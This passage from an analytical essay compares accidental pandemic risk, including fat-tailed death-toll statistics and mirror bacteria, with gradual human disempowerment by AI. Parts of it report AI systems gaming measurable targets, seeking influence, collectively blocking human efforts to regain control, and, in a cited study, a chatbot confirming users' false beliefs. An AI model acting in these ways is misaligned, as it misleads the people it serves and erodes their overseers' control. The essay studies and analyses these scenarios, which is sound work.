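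They also tested whether errors in old records could explain the result. They randomly changed every toll by up to 20%, ten thousand times, and in a separate test they removed up to seven epidemics at random. The tail remained fat each time, but these tests don't make up for the small number of large epidemics. The margin of error on their estimate includes exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, and at the upper end the average would be finite even without a limit.

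The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the choice of curve. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted the same 72 death tolls with a log-normal distribution, which tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. Its tail eventually falls faster than a power law's. He found that the two curves fit the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths, equally well, but the log-normal fit significantly better once he included smaller epidemics. The power law's exponent also kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, as one would expect if the true distribution were log-normal. Artificial epidemics he generated from a log-normal distribution passed Cirillo and Taleb's checks for a fat tail, just as the real ones had.

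Marani and colleagues used a different, larger dataset of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with known death counts for 182. They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population, rather than its total deaths, so a disease that kills slowly over decades counts for less. They found that intensity has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71. Because the number of new epidemics varied ninefold over the period, they estimated the frequency of new epidemics and their severity separately.

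*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) estimates that a pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu now has a return period of about 400 years, or a 0.25% chance each year. The estimate is 59 years for one as intense as Covid-19 was in its first 72 weeks, when governments had reported 3.5 million deaths. The 38% chance of living through a pandemic like Covid-19, given in the paper's summary, is for a much worse event, in which nobody acts to slow the virus and eight times as many people die. It is based on a return period of 209 years and a lifetime of 100. All these figures come from the original article, and the journal has since published a correction, *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), so exact values should be taken from the corrected version.

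Both data sets come mainly from a world without modern medicine. The two deadliest epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list, the Black Death and the plague of Justinian, were outbreaks of plague, which antibiotics can now treat. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 to study those that vaccines and drugs had not affected. Their curve may therefore overstate the toll of a natural pandemic today, and most forecasters in the 2022 tournament lowered the historical rate for this reason.

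The historical curve is also harder to apply to accidents because laboratories keep a different mix of pathogens from the one that caused past epidemics. Most are less dangerous than the diseases on these lists, but a few enhanced viruses might be more dangerous than any of them. The curve could therefore overstate how severe a typical escape would be and understate the worst case.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by modelling the escape of a specific pathogen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote an estimate from Gryphon Scientific's risk assessment that a natural flu virus could kill 4 to 80 million people after escaping from a laboratory, and note that other researchers had suggested up to a billion deaths for some modified pathogens. These estimates suit the agent better than estimates based on medieval plague, but they depend largely on the lethality and R₀ that the modeller assumes,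 and nobody can measure either in humans before an escape.

### How much of the expected harm lies in the tail

A simple calculation shows why the exponent matters. Suppose that every outbreak kills at least 1,000 people, that the chance of exceeding *x* deaths falls as *x* to the power −0.5, and that the distribution stops at 8 billion. Below an exponent of 1, the share of expected deaths that comes from outbreaks larger than *a* is close to

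1 − (*a* / 8 billion)^(1 − α)

For outbreaks that kill more than 80 million people, *a* is a hundredth of the maximum. The square root of a hundredth is a tenth, so these outbreaks account for about 90% of expected deaths, even though only about one outbreak in 310 is that large.

| Exponent | Chance that an outbreak kills over 80 million | Average deaths per outbreak | Share of expected deaths from outbreaks that large |
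|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 310 | 2.8 million | 90% |
| 0.62 | 1 in 1,200 | 680,000 | 83% |
| 0.71 | 1 in 3,100 | 240,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 in 81,000 | 16,000 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 23 million | 3,000 | 0.3% |

Someone who wants to reduce expected deaths should focus almost entirely on the largest outbreaks if the exponent is 0.5, but could ignore them if it is 1.5. The margin of error around Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 0.62 covers nearly all of this range. The exponent of 0.71 is close to what Marani and colleagues found, although they measured intensity and the table uses total deaths.

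Even if the log-normal curve that Corral fitted replaces the power law, outbreaks with more than 80 million deaths still account for about 86% of all deaths, counting any toll above 8 billion as 8 billion. Corral's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust any precise exponent, but the tail remains important.

The lack of observations is a bigger weakness. Of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list, only the Black Death killed more than 80 million people by their average estimate, and the estimates for it range from 75 to 200 million. A claim that 90% of the expected harm comes from outbreaks of this size therefore extrapolates from many smaller epidemics and a single medieval one that large. No known accident has killed close to that many people. The curve also describes only outbreaks that have already become large, and few escapes lead to large outbreaks.

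### Extinction is a separate question

A pandemic that killed 98% of humanity, the share of the Western Abenaki who died, would leave 160 million people alive. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, which would require more than 99.9999% of the world's population to die. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands or an isolated Amazonian tribe. Some people may also have protective genes, and survivors would be harder to infect as they became fewer and more scattered.

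A power law doesn't account for any of this, because it applies the same scaling to the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion as to any other tenfold increase. Disease has rarely wiped out whole species, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention several amphibian species and a species of rat on Christmas Island. There is even less evidence about how many deaths would cause civilisation to collapse and never recover, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

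Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer three rough models of this risk, which they describe as initial guesses. One uses an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. Nobody had checked whether the participants were good at estimating probabilities, and the question did not separate accidents from attacks.

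In another model, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started with an estimate from Gryphon's draft report that research on potential pandemic pathogens in the United States has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse, since the report had rated the two risks about equal, then multiplied by four because they assumed that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, so the annual risk of such a catastrophe is between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.

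Accidents cause half of the pandemics in that model but may account for less than half of the existential risk, because the 1 in 10,000 figure includes cases in which a scientist intends harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the figure "somewhat arbitrary", and nothing in the data supports it over 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The model's earlier steps are more informative about mass death. Excluding misuse, they imply a 0.008% to 0.4% chance of an accidental pandemic somewhere in the world each year. With a toll of 4 to 80 million, that gives 320 to 320,000 expected deaths a year. Even the top of this very wide range does not assume extinction.

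Millett and Snyder-Beattie's remaining model extrapolates from power laws fitted to past violence. Earlier studies had found an exponent of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons and 0.41 for wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these to estimate how often an attack or war would kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that a tenth of such events would end in extinction. For wars, they also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible a tenth of the time. They estimated the annual risk of extinction at 1.4 in a million for terrorism and 0.5 in a million for war. The model does not cover accidents. It is also an extreme extrapolation, since the deadliest bioterrorist attack in their data, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

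In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. This is his overall judgement rather than the output of a model, and he gives no separate number for accidents. If accidents made up only 1% of that risk, they would still have a 1 in 3,000 chance of destroying humanity's future within the century, about eight times the highest figure from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's accident-based model.

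In the tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. For extinction, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The groups disagreed much more about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction than about whether it would happen. Going by these medians, the experts thought about one in three would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in eighty.

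| Estimate | Outcome | Chance | Part due to accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford survey | Extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 | 2% | Unknown |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, pathogen research | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.00016% to 0.008% | Half at most |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction within a century | 0.014% | None |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, war | Extinction within a century | 0.005% | None |
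| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century | 3.3% | Unknown |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 1% | Unknown |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% | Unknown |

The expert figures come from very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts took part, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. The organisers also recruited partly from people who study existential risk, who may have entered the field because they expected a catastrophe. The superforecasters' track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few years.

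The tournament's categories also fit accidents badly, because they distinguish pathogens by whether somebody engineered them, and an accident can involve either kind. A natural virus that escaped from a freezer, as the 1977 flu may have done, would seem to belong with the natural pandemics. Only one question dealt directly with escapes. Forecasters estimated how many would kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, with partial credit for outbreaks of disputed origin. The median expert expected 0.5 such escapes and 3.4 biological weapons attacks on that scale, while the median superforecaster expected 0.68 escapes and 2 attacks.

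The superforecasters expected a slightly higher number of deadly escapes than the experts but considered extinction a hundred times less likely. The experts' own answers are hard to reconcile, because their median forecast for the number of attacks that kill over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or that the experts may have had in mind a cause the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

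Accidents probably make up a small part of the extinction risk. Extinction would require almost every natural limit on a pandemic to fail at once, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect that a pathogen capable of this would probably have been designed to defeat medicine. An attacker could also strike repeatedly or in many places, while an accident usually releases one agent from one building. The main exception would be an escape from a weapons programme that had already made such an agent. Accidents account for a much larger share of the risk from pandemics that kill millions, because an ordinary contagious virus can cause one.

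### Mirror organisms

One line of peaceful research, the creation of mirror organisms, could break this pattern. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues estimated in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most had doubted at first that the danger was serious. After studying it, they recommended in *Science* that nobody create them.

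Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because the immune system recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. The molecules of mirror bacteria would be mirror images of the usual ones, so the defences of humans, animals and plants might respond weakly or not at all. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

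Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that such bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of what limits an ordinary pandemic would then help little, because people cannot avoid soil and water indefinitely. A remote island would not protect people for long if animals or wind carried the bacteria there. Drugs might save some patients and resistant crops some harvests, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem, and the bacteria would keep evolving in the wild.

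The warning depends on inferences about an organism that nobody has tested. Experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke an antibody response, but the immune system might respond differently to a living infection. Mirror bacteria might also grow poorly outdoors, since they could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and the uncertainty of their analysis, but they argue that the possible harm is too great to accept when the benefits are small and mostly available in other ways. They would not place new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which may lead to long-lasting medicines.

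An accident with mirror life would be enough to cause the harm they describe, whereas some other extinction scenarios need a malicious designer. They considered containing the bacteria with physical barriers or by making them depend on a substance absent from nature, and judged that evolution, human error or equipment failure could defeat either method. A scientist might create the organism to manufacture drugs, then lose control of it through the same kind of mistake that released anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

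Later responses have differed more in emphasis than in their view of the worst case. In Think Global Health, supporters of the warning report that researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. They also want binding policy, because voluntary restraint would not stop someone who wanted to do harm. CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, organised a workshop with a session on alternative perspectives. The workshop's programme included the question of how safety rules could keep up with the science "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work".

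Ord, the tournament's forecasters, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie all made their estimates before the 2024 warning. Someone who finds the warning convincing should attribute a larger share of long-term extinction risk to accidents than those estimates suggest, but only if scientists go on to build the organism. The warning does not change estimates of how many people would die if an existing flu virus escaped.

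## Whether gradual drift can amount to a catastrophe

A pandemic is a catastrophe because of the people it kills. Gradual drift might kill nobody for decades, so whether it can be a catastrophe depends on what people would lose along with their influence, and on whether they could ever get it back.

### How institutions could stop needing people

The most developed argument that they could not is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In their account, economies, cultures and states now serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so those who run them have reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because no society has ever existed without it, and they fear that AI will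 remove it.

In the economy, firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, households would lose most of their wages, and firms could earn more by supplying other automated firms. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up their replacement. The change could look like success at first. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last.

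Culture has depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited the damage murderous ideologies could do, though it did not prevent them. AI could write, recommend and repeat ideas without any human believers. It could also test many versions of a message and keep those that hold attention best, faster than people learn to resist them.

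Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is part of why rulers funded schools and extended political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and enforced its laws with machines would need its citizens even less, and it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

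A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one without creating new problems. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would lose political power because they would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

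The process could end in two ways. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in how it runs. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get necessities, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. The second outcome could lead to extinction, and almost everyone would call it a catastrophe, but the argument that it could happen is weaker. Competition explains why firms would replace workers, but people would go hungry in a very rich economy only if governments also failed to protect a modest minimum. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen once rulers have no practical need for their people.

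### Other accounts of slow failure

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in collapse instead. In her example, set in 2040, society has been weakened by AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle, so a modest shock causes failures that spread from one system to the next. She compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial. Her diagram includes partial recoveries, so a few good years would not prove that the danger had passed. Her hypothesis also connects the two dangers, because an escaped pathogen could be the final shock. If people no longer trusted health officials, society might collapse in an outbreak it would otherwise have survived.

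In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow failure and a sudden one. In the slow one, AI makes people better at achieving whatever they can measure, while goals they cannot measure suffer. Suppose a health ministry tells an AI system to shorten hospital waiting lists. The system could treat patients faster or make it harder to join a list, and the official figures would improve either way. In the sudden failure, training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on AI systems seeking power, so it does not need the sudden failure. The slow failure supports their argument because it shows how conditions could get worse while the statistics improve.

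Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) made an argument that extends beyond AI in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They objected that researchers had concentrated on dramatic events that could kill everyone directly. The harm an event does also depends on how vulnerable a society is and how exposed its people are, so a civilisation could be in danger without facing any unusual hazard. Liu and colleagues added that work to reduce direct hazards could increase this vulnerability. For instance, a government might prevent laboratory accidents by handing all monitoring to AI, but lose the staff who could take over if the system failed.

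### Whether people would notice and resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such accounts leave out the public. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he says Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and others describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their feedback loops all make the process worse. Yet people who expect to lose their jobs or freedom often organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. The workers now under threat include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

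He also doubts that countries would all decline together, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use it. Finally, he expects people to react to predictions about AI as well as to AI itself. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in social life that people cause because they believe extremely advanced AI is coming. Such a reaction could redirect or stop AI development before the predicted change arrived.

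Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. If AI removes that kind of power, protest would work best while AI was still a poor substitute for people. But that is also when the harm would be hardest to see and wages might be rising. Small losses of control may be hard to detect at any stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice them until they had given up their authority.

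Jedlička thinks drift could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it, and he does not claim that societies will always correct themselves. His criticism is a good reason to lower the probability of a smooth, worldwide decline. It is less reassuring about harm in general, because one alternative he considers plausible is violent conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it.

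### What researchers have measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how chatbots affect their users' independence. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. In others, it wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner.

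Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

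They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose during that time, but they could not establish why. The models had changed, users may have become more willing to confide in them, and different people may have been rating conversations.

The ratings give some evidence on whether people notice. Users approved of conversations with at least a moderate risk more often than average. They also approved more often than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had sent a message they regretted. People may therefore find it harder to recognise a false belief, which feels the same as a true one, than a bad decision.

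The percentages are approximate. The classifier rated severity on four levels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, so it may still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they could rarely tell what users did next. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently.

A more basic limitation is that the study measured individuals. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their judgements or actions do not reflect their values. By that definition, someone could be fully empowered in a country where votes no longer affected anything, so the 0.076% does not estimate how far gradual disempowerment has gone. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible link, which they did not test. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work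 that reflects human values less well.

Some measures of society as a whole already exist, such as labour's share of output. In the US, that share had long been stable when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, which suggests that firms there still needed workers. They propose also measuring AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the proportion of popular content it produces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. Any of these measures could mislead. For example, if AI wrote most laws but made them shorter, the last measure would improve while human involvement fell. Christiano's warning applies here too, since a government that rewarded officials for good scores might get better scores without more human influence.

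### Whether losing influence is harmful if life improves

People could lose influence and still live better than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but no longer have a meaningful say in the direction of civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues agree that relative disempowerment need not lower anyone's quality of life. They compare it to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, although the surrounding states leave them little influence.

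Not every loss of skill or control is harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who have GPS lose little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. People also choose to defer to doctors, often wisely. A sceptic could add that most individuals have never had much say over their economy or government, so they would have little to lose.

One reply is that people's influence protects them against worse treatment later. In the invented welfare case, officials who cannot decide a claim without AI cannot tell when the system starts to refuse valid ones, and claimants cannot make them find out. The payments may be generous for years, but claimants could do nothing to keep them generous. On this view, the harm is the loss of protection, and its size depends on how likely the worse treatment is. The oil states suggest that this danger is real, but Norway became rich from oil and remained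 a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its people kept working and paying taxes. Both sides can therefore cite Norway as evidence, either that good institutions last or that they last while the state still needs its citizens.

The other reply is that influence is valuable in itself. Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it had chosen. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go has no reason to accept this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence matter requires a value judgement. It rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that a single score for everybody doesn't show how influence is shared. A society in which a thousand people controlled all the AI might score fairly well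 even though almost everyone had lost their influence.

### When change becomes irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic means of restoring it. The second condition is much harder to establish than the first, because a survey could show that people have little influence this year but not that they will never regain it.

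In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano explained how the second condition might come about. He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. By then, he argued, people would have no alternative to relying on them, and together the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Before that point, the obstacles would be more ordinary, such as experienced staff retiring, colleges closing courses that nobody takes, and organisations writing their procedures around software.

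*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a model to estimate how long societies would have before the point of no return. The model assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year, and tests rates from 3% to 15%. If the loss compounded at a constant rate, half the capacity would be gone in about 23 years at 3%, eight years at 8% and four years at 15%. The rates come from research on other subjects, such as the knowledge firms lose when they outsource work. One of the studies cited to support the 8% rate found that people who relied on AI lost 10% to 15% of a skill per month, which would compound to more than 70% in a year. The model is useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions, but it cannot be used to date the point of no return.

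Every past regime has eventually changed or fallen, which is somewhat reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues respond that those regimes all depended on human workers and soldiers, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that could manage without people would not have this weakness. Nobody can test this claim, because no such regime has ever existed.

A more practical dispute is about countries that adopt AI slowly. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. If they do, some will keep skills and institutions that others have lost, and could help those others recover. Kulveit and colleagues worry that cautious countries would become poorer and weaker than their rivals, and conclude that restraint requires international coordination. Drift is much easier to reverse if caution only slightly slows a country's growth than if it leads to the country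 losing its independence.

### Drift and an accidental pandemic compared

Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's comparison of nuclear weapons and climate change. Nuclear weapons pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, while climate change is a continuous process with delayed effects, in which some harm is certain and the main question is how much. An accidental pandemic resembles the nuclear risk, and gradual drift resembles climate change, except that nobody can measure human influence the way scientists measure the temperature of the atmosphere.

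| | Accidental pandemic | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | An escape on a particular day, followed by weeks or months of spread | Years or decades, with no clear beginning |
| Warning | Near misses and small outbreaks beforehand, but little time once a pandemic starts | Plenty of time, but the early signs may look like progress |
| Reversibility | The dead are lost, but surviving institutions can recover | Easy at first, then harder as people lose skills and bargaining power |
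| Measurability | Researchers can count escapes and deaths, though records are incomplete | No agreed measure of influence |
| Attribution | Investigators can often trace the source, but some disputes last for decades | Many organisations contribute, and none causes the outcome alone |
| Chance to learn | Small accidents teach lessons before a large one | Countries can learn from each other if they change at different speeds |

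Whether a harm can be traced to a source affects what governments can do about it. After an accident, they can close a laboratory, punish negligence or change a rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many contributors and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the response would have to come "downstream", in how societies integrate AI and meet people's needs, because there may be no faulty system to repair.

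Countries may at first find it easier to learn from one another's mistakes with gradual drift than with a pandemic. A country that sees its neighbour's officials lose the ability to run a welfare office can train its own officials, whereas no country can watch a global pandemic from outside. But this advantage disappears if countries change at the same pace, or if competition forces them to copy one another even when they know the result.

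### Why an annual probability does not suit drift

An annual probability works reasonably well for accidents because last year's luck hardly affects this year's risk. Drift accumulates, so its danger in 2040 depends on what people handed over in the 2030s. If *h*₁ is the chance of passing a point of no return in the first year, *h*₂ the chance in the second year if it has not happened yet, and so on, the chance of passing it within *n* years is

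1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ)

Suppose an accidental pandemic has a constant 1% chance each year. The chance of at least one is about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Suppose also that the yearly chance of irreversible drift starts at only 0.1% but grows by a fifth every year. The cumulative chance is less than 3% over ten years and about 71% over thirty. Someone who assumed the first decade's average rate would continue would predict less than 8% over thirty years. However, if people reacted as Jedlička expects, the yearly chance might rise for a while and then fall, and a forecast based on the worst years would be too high.

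Forecasters also have to decide what the probability refers to. An escape happens on a date, even if nobody discovers it until later, but people could disagree for decades about whether a society had passed the point of no return, so forecasters would first need a threshold. Kasirzadeh suggests basing thresholds on risk assessments, historical precedents and expert opinion, and revising them regularly, but she does not propose a value. Kulveit and colleagues list the question among their research priorities.

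A useful indicator might be how long it would take people to resume a task without AI. Once a year, a welfare office could have its staff decide a sample of claims without AI, then compare their speed and accuracy with earlier years. If the time needed to restore full service grew from a week to a year and then to a decade, that would be a warning even if every claimant was satisfied. Courts, banks and armies could run similar tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also suggests long-term studies for military systems, which could reveal a decline before its worst effects. Forecasters could then estimate the chance that, by 2050, most essential services would need more than ten years to recover. That forecast could be checked, although a recovery time of more than ten years is only a stand-in for permanent loss.

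Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with 40 of the 50 percentage points falling between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement about the most extreme outcome, and it does not cover the chance that people lose influence but survive.

### A pandemic with survivors and a lasting loss of control

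Some people rank drift above a pandemic, even if the pandemic kills hundreds of millions and the drift kills nobody, because humanity could recover from the pandemic but might not recover from the drift. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity can recover, as it did from the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. It calls a risk existential if humanity cannot recover, as with permanent disempowerment.

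If a pandemic killed 800 million people and the survivors took a century to rebuild, later generations could still choose their governments, change their economies and correct their ancestors' mistakes. They could do none of this after a permanent transfer of control to AI. If humanity lasts for thousands of years and future people matter as much as those alive now, the transfer would affect far more people than the pandemic and change the long-term future more.

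The reply is that mass death is a catastrophe whatever follows. Each of the 800 million would lose the rest of their life, and nothing the survivors rebuilt could compensate them. Someone who lives comfortably under institutions they cannot influence has lost something too, but most people would choose that over dying. Grey and Segerie's categories describe how an event affects humanity's potential, but concluding that the event with the greater effect is worse requires a further moral argument.

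The ranking also depends heavily on whether the loss of control is permanent. If people regained control after two hundred years, humanity would have recovered, and by the same categories drift would no longer be existential. Calling drift existential therefore requires a forecast that the loss will last, while counting the deaths in a pandemic does not. A pandemic might also do lasting damage if it struck a society as fragile as the one Kasirzadeh imagines and the survivors never rebuilt. The disagreement matters most for relative disempowerment, in which people lose their influence but live well. Under absolute disempowerment they could also lose their lives, and someone who counts only deaths would then have as much reason to fear drift as a pandemic.

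## Whether a rare disaster should count for more than its expected harm

Suppose a government has enough money to remove only one of two dangers. One is a kind of laboratory accident with a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, which would kill 10 million people. The other is a slow social harm that kills 10,000 people every year. Both have an expected harm of 10,000 deaths a year. If the world's 8 billion people are all equally at risk, each person also has the same chance of dying from either danger, about 1 in 800,000 a year.

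Many people think the government should prevent the disaster. Some argue that the figure of 10,000 is too low for the accident. Others accept the figure but give extra weight to deaths that happen all at once, or to irreversible losses. Evidence could in principle show whether the figure is wrong, but whether simultaneous deaths deserve extra weight is largely a question of values.

### Outcomes missing from the estimate

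An estimate of 10 million deaths per accident may leave out the worst cases. If one accident in 100 killed a billion people instead, the average toll would be 0.99 × 10 million + 0.01 × 1 billion, or 19.9 million. Expected deaths would rise from 10,000 to 19,900 a year, so preventing the accident would save almost twice as many lives as ending the steady loss. If only one accident in 1,000 were that bad, expected deaths would rise by about 10%. So few past epidemics were that large that they provide little evidence for choosing between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

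Analysts tend to miss unprecedented disasters because they infer future dangers only from past ones, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the "Lucretius problem". Since nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has thought of, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurers then estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they estimated their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues designed their method for AI risks, but it would suit laboratory accidents too. Writing out every step of a frightening scenario can also lower the estimate, because the scenario may then look less plausible.

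Uncertainty about the probability can also raise expected harm. Published estimates of the chance of an escape differ more than a thousandfold. If 0.1% is a compromise between two equally plausible estimates, 0.01% and 1%, their average is about 0.5% and the expected toll is about 50,000 deaths a year. But someone who reached 0.1% by averaging the possibilities has already accounted for this uncertainty and shouldn't adjust for it again.

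These are all corrections to the expected harm, so even someone who thinks that only expected deaths should count ought to accept them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Corrections of this kind might have no natural stopping point, according to the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, by the Harvard economist Weitzman (2009). The theorem combines a common way of measuring losses with a limit on what people can learn from data.

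Economists usually assume that a loss hurts more the less people have left. In one common version, welfare is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a share of its present level. Losing half of consumption then lowers welfare by 1, losing 99% lowers it by 99, and losing everything lowers it without limit. If scientists knew exactly how widely outcomes vary, they could perhaps treat the extreme ones as vanishingly rare. But they have to estimate the variation from limited data, so they must allow for its being larger than it looks. This gives the distribution a fatter tail, which means that extreme outcomes get more probability. More data reduce this extra probability, but no finite amount eliminates it.

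Weitzman showed that, as outcomes get worse, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. In symbols,

E[*M* | *λ*] → ∞ as *λ* → ∞

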